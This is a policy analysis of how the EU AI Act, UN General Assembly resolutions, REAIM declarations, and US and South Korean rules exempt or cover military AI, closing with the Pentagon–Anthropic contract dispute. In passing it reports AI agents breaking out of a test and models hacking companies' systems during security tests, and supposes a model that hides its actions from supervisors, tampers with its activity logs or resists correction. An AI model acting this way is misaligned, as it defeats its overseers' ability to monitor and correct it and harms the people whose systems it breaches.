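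However, the same recital exempts a company's own model from the duties if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines accordingly count internal use as placing on the market only if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that automates a laboratory's research could be covered or exempt, although Pistillo regards such use as potentially among the most dangerous.

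The research exclusions add to the uncertainty. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals law, which treats experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year differently from product development. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not research meant to make a company's next model more capable. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect test, since scientific projects can also be very large, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A state institute that trained a huge model purely for science might therefore qualify.

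Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Read alone, this exclusion would exempt every training run from the Act, but the Commission expects companies to notify it of large runs and to manage their risks from the start. The exclusion and the Commission's position are consistent if the early duties apply only to models that companies intend to place on the market. It is still unclear which stages of development Article 2(8) covers, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

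### Three cases

If a company sells a model to both banks and an army, the army's own use is exempt, but the company must still meet all its duties for the model, including those on loss of control. This leaves a gap in incident reporting. The company must report serious incidents to the Commission, but it depends on the army to learn about those on military networks, and a government could withhold the details on national security grounds.

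If the army retrained the model itself, it would not normally take over the company's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. The definition of a provider also requires placing the model on the market.

The second case, a version built only for a defence ministry, is the least settled. If the company adapts a model it already sells, the guidelines treat the adaptation as a further stage of the same model's lifecycle. The company's risk assessment should then cover the defence version, even though the finished military system is exempt.

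If the company trains a new model for the ministry alone, much depends on the contract. Selling the ministry a finished model looks like commercial supply, and under the guidelines, copying a model onto a customer's own computers is a way of placing it on the market. If the ministry instead commissions the model and keeps it, the contractor can argue that it was only working on the ministry's behalf. Under the guidelines, whoever commissions a model and then places it on the market is its provider, but a ministry that keeps the model to itself does not place it on the market. *La Quadrature du Net* would matter here because a private company is involved, and the Court might reject a claim that national security put the company's work beyond EU law.

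The third case is a model that a state trains in-house, for example on a defence ministry's own supercomputer. The Act almost certainly does not apply while the ministry is training the model. If the ministry then uses it only for military planning, there is no commercial supply, and the ministry can also invoke the reservation of competence. Use for surveillance is slightly less clear, because the model would affect people's rights and the Commission treats some internal use of that kind as placing on the market. An intelligence agency could still rely on the reservation of competence, but an immigration office that trained its own model to help decide asylum claims could not.

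Deleting Article 2(3) would therefore change little for a military model that stays in the state's possession, because the Act regulates products on a market and the model would not be on one. This weakens the self-exemption argument, since the Act may omit state training runs because of its design rather than because governments refuse to accept limits on them. The Act also could not be used unchanged as a template for a loss-of-control limit, which would have to cover training whether or not anyone intended to sell the resulting model.

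### Military AI in civilian life

The exemption assumes that users can tell military AI from civilian AI and will apply the Act when a system moves from one to the other. Besliu (2026) collected doubts about this in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. A system built only for an army has not gone through the conformity assessment, the check on risk management, data and cybersecurity that the Act requires of high-risk systems. Its developers may have trained it on classified data, or on data from people who never agreed to its use.

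Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers gathered their data or what they assumed. This would be a serious problem even if every user obeyed Recital 24. A city council that buys a former military surveillance system can test how accurately it recognises faces, but may not be able to find out whose faces the developers used to build it.

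Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI lacks governance, because defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are in practice mandatory. That is a fair correction, but these standards need not test for what the Act protects, such as fundamental rights. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX says that military systems change constantly, so a single check would not be enough.

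The EU funds several projects with possible military and civilian uses. The European Defence Fund is paying €18 million for FaRADAI, which develops AI for military settings with little data, and €13.5 million for EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra, which leads EU-GUARDIAN, also markets a platform called IndraMind for both defence and civil infrastructure. This does not prove that exempt technology has already reached civilian customers, and Hensoldt, a German company involved in FaRADAI, told Besliu that nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the systems after the funding ends.

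The Act can also affect the military systems it exempts. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns defence ministries that exemptions will protect them less than they expect, since the boundaries between civilian and military AI are "at best" porous. Civilian rules influence which products companies develop, and armies buy many of those products. A supplier that serves both markets can either build two versions or sell everyone the one that complies with the Act. Vogiatzoglou suspects that separate security versions will often be unprofitable, in which case the exemption may matter less in practice than its wording suggests. This is more likely for ordinary software than for the most powerful models, because a government may be willing to pay for its own version of those.

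Governments could also blur the distinction between national and public security. Vogiatzoglou fears that some will stretch the definition of national security to cover border management, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the distinction, and national authorities may differ on where it lies.

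### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines only on 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement of the Act began just after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test that July. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both firms had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency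 measures*).

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions about loss of control concern what models did in testing, before any customer was involved. The Commission is thus treating companies' internal conduct as a matter for its oversight, even if some points about internal use remain unclear.

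In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power use.

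The EU is pressing for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur. A defence laboratory's AI agents could cause such an incident as easily as a company's. If they did, the Commission could question any company whose commercial model was involved, but would have no clear power to question the laboratory.

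## The UN General Assembly: separate resolutions for civilian and military AI

The European exemptions free governments from legal duties. Resolutions on AI from the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, are only recommendations, so leaving military AI out of them exempts nobody. The omission does affect what diplomats discuss, what UN staff write reports about and which experts they consult.

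The Assembly has more power over the bodies it creates than over governments. A resolution can restrict a panel of experts to studying civilian AI, but it cannot oblige any government to act on the panel's findings.

AI has become one of the Assembly's main subjects. In the annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke addressed it, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

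### The civilian resolutions

The United States led the drafting of the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, 78/265, which passed on 21 March 2024. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". China led the next one, 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which also covers only non-military AI. Both passed without a vote.

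China was willing to have the UN address military AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed the importance of the military side and expressed support for a possible General Assembly resolution on it.

In September 2024, heads of state and government adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration, together with an annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact. The Compact sets out what governments will do "in the non-military domain". The leaders addressed military AI separately, in the Pact itself, where they decided to keep assessing its risks and possible benefits.

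The Assembly created the two bodies promised in the Compact on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report summarizing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and others discuss the Panel's report and compare their approaches. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, neither body has regulatory powers.

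### How the limit on the Panel and the Dialogue arose

The first paragraph of Resolution 79/325 states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". Earlier drafts were looser, and the table compares three of them with the final text. It also shows what governments planned to agree on AI governance by their 2027 review of the Compact.

| Version | What the text confines to non-military AI | Planned agreement on AI governance |
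|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | Nothing new: it only describes the Compact as non-military | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review |
| Revision 3 (June 2025) | The resolution | A separate resolution before the review |
| Revision 4 (July 2025) | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text (August 2025) | The same as revision 4 | Consultations to reach "common understandings" |

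The second revision of the United Nations draft resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Compact, so the Panel could have argued that its own work had no such limit. The third revision, dated 24 June, came closer to setting one. It said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. But this described the resolution rather than the Panel's work, so a Panel member could still have pointed out that nothing forbade writing about military systems.

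The fourth revision, which the United Nations published on 17 July, removed this freedom by adding the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly kept the wording almost unchanged. The published drafts do not show which government asked for the addition, so its motive is unknown.

The limit is in the resolution's preamble, which normally gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs that contain the decisions, so a lawyer might question its legal force. In practice the UN treats the limit as part of the Panel's mandate, and the *FAQ* says the Panel will examine AI "in the non-military domain".

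The final wording leaves some room in what the Panel can study. The third revision mentioned the "development or use" of AI for military purposes, but the final text refers only to AI "for military purposes". A model that a company trains for general use has no particular military purpose, even if armies later buy it. The resolution also does not mention national security, unlike the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act, so the Panel could arguably study how a civilian intelligence agency uses AI to sort intercepted messages.

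Governments were also cautious about civilian AI, and reduced what they might have to agree on it in the same weeks that they excluded military AI from the Panel's work. The third revision provided for a full Assembly resolution on AI governance, the fourth for a negotiated declaration, and the final text only for consultations, whose results will feed into the 2027 review.

### The military resolutions

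Before 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Assembly had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, but not one on military AI as a whole.

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution on military AI in October 2024, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239. Whereas the civilian resolutions exclude military AI, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". It covers the whole life cycle of military AI, from "pre-design" through development and testing to decommissioning. It therefore applies to a defence laboratory's training run, unlike the Council of Europe's convention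 and, in all likelihood, the AI Act.

The resolution does not, however, restrict what that laboratory or anyone else may build. It affirms that international law applies to military AI, including humanitarian law (the rules on the conduct of war) and human rights law. It encourages governments to discuss military AI and address its risks and opportunities, and it asks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect their views.

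The two tracks exist partly for organisational reasons. The Assembly divides its work among main committees, and the military resolutions came through the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Resolution 79/325 went straight to the full Assembly under an agenda item on strengthening the UN system. A government could support this arrangement without taking a view on whether its army should accept limits.

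UN Secretary-General Guterres's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) reproduces replies from 31 governments and the EU. Some wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present, and several rejected even voluntary norms on responsible development and use. Some also wanted a dedicated UN process, which others thought inappropriate for now. The report also records the view that rules should depend on how people apply AI "rather than on the technology itself". A cap on training compute regulates the technology itself, because it restricts a model before anyone has decided how to use it.

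In his own conclusions, Guterres called the possible integration of civilian AI into the military domain "a growing cause for concern" and urged governments to examine how the line between civilian and military AI was blurring. He recommended that they take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, which arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate presented the talks as the main new element of the text and part of a gradual approach without a fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. UN staff estimated the extra cost at about $78,000. In its description of the talks, UNODA notes that its task was to support the meeting and send the First Committee a factual summary.

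### How the major powers voted

The First Committee approved the 2024 resolution by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against and 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The UN General Assembly recorded a vote of 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, in the full Assembly.

A year later the numbers were similar, but the United States had changed sides. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as opposing the 2025 text. The Assembly also voted that day on autonomous weapons and on a new resolution demanding human control of nuclear weapons command systems, including those that use AI.

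In the table, "for or absent" means that a state neither voted against the text nor abstained. The three numbers are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | Result | United States | Russia | China | France and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (First Committee) | 165–2–6 | Co-sponsor | Against | For or absent | Co-sponsors |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
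| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For or absent |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Not against | Against |

The nuclear resolution had the least support. It was the only one of these that made a specific demand about control of particular weapons, and the only one that France and Britain opposed. Autonomous weapons came up again in autumn 2026, when 163 states supported a resolution, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

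### Why the United States and Russia objected

The American delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. The delegate said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate welcomed talks on military AI with other countries, as long as they took place outside the UN.

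This was a large reaction to a three-day meeting, but the United States also objected to the paragraphs affirming that human rights law applies to military AI. Those paragraphs were already in the 2024 draft, which the United States had co-sponsored. The text had changed less than American policy had under President Trump, who took office in January 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links the vote to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to technology leaders' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work.

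The United States has been just as hostile to the UN's work on civilian AI. When the Assembly voted on the 40 members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them, according to AP (2026). Because the Panel is not allowed to work on military AI, the United States cannot have cast that vote to protect its armed forces. A general objection to the UN governing AI can explain it.

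Russia had different reasons. Its delegate complained that the military resolution promoted a purely Western approach based on "responsible use", a concept whose criteria do not exist in humanitarian law. The delegate also said that exaggerating the risks of AI was unacceptable. In Russia's view, AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. Russia did not want human rights law or non-governmental organisations involved, and suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution but still submitted detailed views for Guterres's report, so it was willing to discuss military AI at the UN on its own terms.

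Other governments shared some of these complaints. Iran abstained, arguing that it was too early to claim that international law fully applies to AI. India voted for the resolution but rejected the application of human rights law in armed conflict. Mexico and Egypt also voted in favour but wanted stronger wording on human control. Like Russia, Mexico disliked the term "responsible use", but for almost the opposite reason. It feared that the countries already using military AI would decide what counted as responsible.

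No state seems to have objected to the exclusion of civilian AI from the resolution on military AI. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* shows separate votes on fourteen of the resolution's paragraphs, but not on the one that sets its scope.

### One model in two tracks

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to banks and hospitals. An army buys a copy, trains it further on its own data and uses it to plan operations on a classified network. If the model had learned during the company's training to hide its actions from the people supervising it, the army's copy might well do the same.

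The Panel can study the company's model. Loss of control falls within its mandate, which covers AI's risks without listing them, and within the Dialogue's topics, which include safe AI systems and "robust human oversight". The Panel's leadership also knows the subject. In March 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. The UN scheduled the Panel's first report for the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

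Once the army adapts its copy for military use, the Panel no longer covers that copy. The military resolutions do, since they apply to procurement, testing and use. But the military track has no scientific panel, only discussions among governments with some outside participants. These discussions also tend to treat human control differently, as a question about the use of force. Guterres's report lists "loss of human control, especially in the context of the use of force" as a concern, which mainly means that a machine might select and attack a target without a person's decision. A planning system that never fires a weapon could still evade its operators' control. The report touches on this danger by listing "unintended behaviour" among the technical risks, but does not develop it.

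Information could therefore pass more easily from the civilian track to the military one than the other way. If the company discovered the model tampering with its own activity logs and published the finding, the Panel could report it and the army could read it. If the army discovered the tampering, it would not have to tell anyone and the Panel would have no mandate to ask, so the hospitals using the same model might never find out.

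A model that a defence ministry trains itself is a harder case, because the Panel could not examine it at any stage. The military track covers the model's whole development but has no one to assess it. The Panel, the UN's more capable body, therefore cannot examine the government projects that a worldwide cap on training compute would most need to include.

The Panel could still produce evidence that applies to such projects. If research on commercial models showed that systems above a certain size often resist correction, the same would probably be true of a ministry's model of the same kind, whatever its purpose. Governments could use the finding to justify a limit on both. But they would have to draw that conclusion themselves, because the Panel may not work on military AI or prescribe policy.

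### The vote of November 2026 and Guterres's call

Russia has been willing to work on the civilian track. In late November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Chinese edition of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports that the draft expressly excludes military applications.

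The United States, Britain, Japan and Norway were among the states that voted against the draft. None of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned the exclusion of military AI. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence the coming review of the Compact before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

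Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) paraphrases Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as blaming Western governments for using "various pretexts" to delay decisions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else in the draft had apparently accepted that a general resolution on AI would not cover military uses.

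On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Whether such a framework would cover military AI depends largely on where governments negotiate it. The Global Dialogue can address only non-military AI unless the Assembly changes its mandate. The First Committee can discuss military AI, but its resolutions have so far excluded civilian AI. A framework for both would need a new negotiation or a wider mandate for one of the existing tracks.

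Governments will have an opportunity to make such a change close to Guterres's deadline. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, and the Assembly will review the Compact during the session that begins that September. Under resolution 79/325, the Assembly may then decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and governments could use that review to remove the limit they added in July 2025.

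## What states accept when the subject is their own military AI

Military AI that falls outside the Council of Europe's convention, the AI Act and the work of the UN's scientific panel may still be subject to other rules. The strongest is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy.

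The duty to review weapons is binding, begins during development and has no exception for national security. It would help with a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but much less with loss of control, because reviewers ask whether armed forces could use a weapon lawfully, not whether people could correct or stop it. A general planning model may not count as a weapon. Each state also carries out its own reviews and need not show anyone the results.

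Governments have since made several promises that deal with military AI by name. None of the international ones is legally binding.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The State Department called it "a series of non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, written for the Pentagon's news service, reported that 47 states had endorsed it by late 2023. China and Russia had not.

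States that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, accept that military AI must comply with international law and operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration also covers development. In the text reprinted with a commentary by the Lieber Institute, a centre at the West Point military academy, states promise measures "throughout the life cycle" of military AI, including legal reviews, testing, and senior officials' oversight of the applications with the gravest consequences.

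One measure in the declaration comes close to a rule on loss of control. Under it, armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour in their AI systems and respond, for example by switching off a deployed system. But the declaration does not limit how capable those systems can be, and states that endorse it report on their own progress and choose what to publish.

Washington announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Later summits were held in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and each of the three produced a document for governments to endorse. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 countries endorsed the first document and more than 60 endorsed the second. The United States endorsed the first two but not the 2026 document, and China endorsed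 only the first.

Only 35 of the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

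The 2026 document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and robust testing. Governments also agreed to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Each government decides for itself what that phrase permits, so the document in effect contains a self-judging clause even though it is voluntary.

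A government that declines a pledge without legal force must have some reason other than avoiding a legal obligation. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The American refusal also fits the change of policy under President Trump, whose government voted against the UN resolution on military AI that its predecessor had co-sponsored. RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be another summit.

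### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one point about military AI, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a signed text, and the statement is not a treaty. They did not define human control or arrange any way to check it, and Biden left office two months later.

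The statement is also narrow, because it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI could influence that decision without making it. If an early-warning system misread a satellite image and reported incoming missiles, a president who then ordered a strike would retain formal control but act on false information. The first version of the American declaration was broader and called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

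Neither leader gave up anything his armed forces were known to want, so the statement is modest evidence that either state is willing to accept limits. It also did not lead the United States to support a wider rule, and in 2025 the country voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has been ratified by 128 countries. In 2019 its parties, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states should assess risks when they design, develop and test weapons that use new technology.

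Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026. At the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, but they failed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others could view it less favorably.

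The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement that all the others want. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Most governments were therefore prepared to accept binding limits on one kind of military AI, but some of the governments with the most to give up were not.

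Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much military AI, because it would cover only machines that apply force. A defence ministry could comply fully and still train a very large model to write software or plan logistics.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

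The Call is a pledge and not a treaty, so it does not bind the six governments with respect to their own AI. The promised testing would not necessarily give outsiders access to a defence laboratory, since a government could decide that outside testing of a secret model was not appropriate. The United States and China did not sign.

### American rules for American agencies

National rules can be binding where international promises are not. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad set of American federal rules on AI. It required companies, but not government laboratories, to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department and to share the results of their safety tests.

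Biden dealt with national security systems in a separate memorandum, which the order had told officials to prepare. He signed it on 24 October 2024, together with a framework for the agencies concerned. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from the actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, or tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Other "high-impact" uses required risk assessments, testing and trained operators, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

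Here the government filled the gap left by its own exemption, but with different kinds of rules. The framework mostly governed how agencies used AI. Its checks were internal, with agencies keeping inventories of their high-impact systems and answering to officials within the executive branch.

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty for companies. The revocation did not mention the memorandum, but three days later Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The memorandum's standing has been uncertain since then, and outsiders have few ways to find out how far agencies still follow it. The exemption outlasted the order, and the White House budget office again left out national security systems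 when it issued new rules for civilian agencies in April 2025.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive does cover development. Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it, unless it belongs to an exempt category, such as certain systems that defend bases under human supervision. The officials look for evidence that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can deactivate it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

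The directive is a fairly concrete example of a state limiting its own development of military AI. It binds staff throughout the department and applies before anyone has built the weapon. But the department can rewrite it on its own. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive and to submit yearly reports on the autonomous weapons it approves, which gives legislators some oversight but no veto.

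### South Korea's exemption

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is one of the few comprehensive AI laws outside Europe. Article 4 excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security and leaves the details to a presidential decree, so the executive helps define the limits of its own exemption.

"Solely" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act, so only a model that the army alone commissions and uses can be fully exempt from the law.

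The exemption matters for loss of control because the Korean law also sets special safety duties for AI trained with very large amounts of computing. Under the decree, these duties can apply from 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The developer of an exempt defence model trained with as much computing would have none of these duties. Unlike Biden's order, the Act does not call for separate rules on military AI.

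South Korea exempts its armed forces from its binding AI law but has accepted voluntary standards for them. It hosted the 2024 REAIM summit, endorsed the 2026 document and, with the Netherlands, introduced the General Assembly's resolution on military AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit a state's use of AI through contract terms. Anthropic did this with Claude, its AI model, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic allowed the agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement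 worth up to $200 million with those terms in place.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

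The Pentagon objected to a company having any say. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. An army could hardly rely on this during an attack. Michael also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

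On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Days earlier he had also threatened to invoke a law under which the government could have compelled the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

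Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the first statute. The evidence undermined Michael's warning, because once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic while treating it as a possible saboteur, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

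On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear concerns future versions more than the copy already in use, so Anthropic's lack of access to that copy does not fully answer it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation because it was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

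Neither ruling is necessarily final. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

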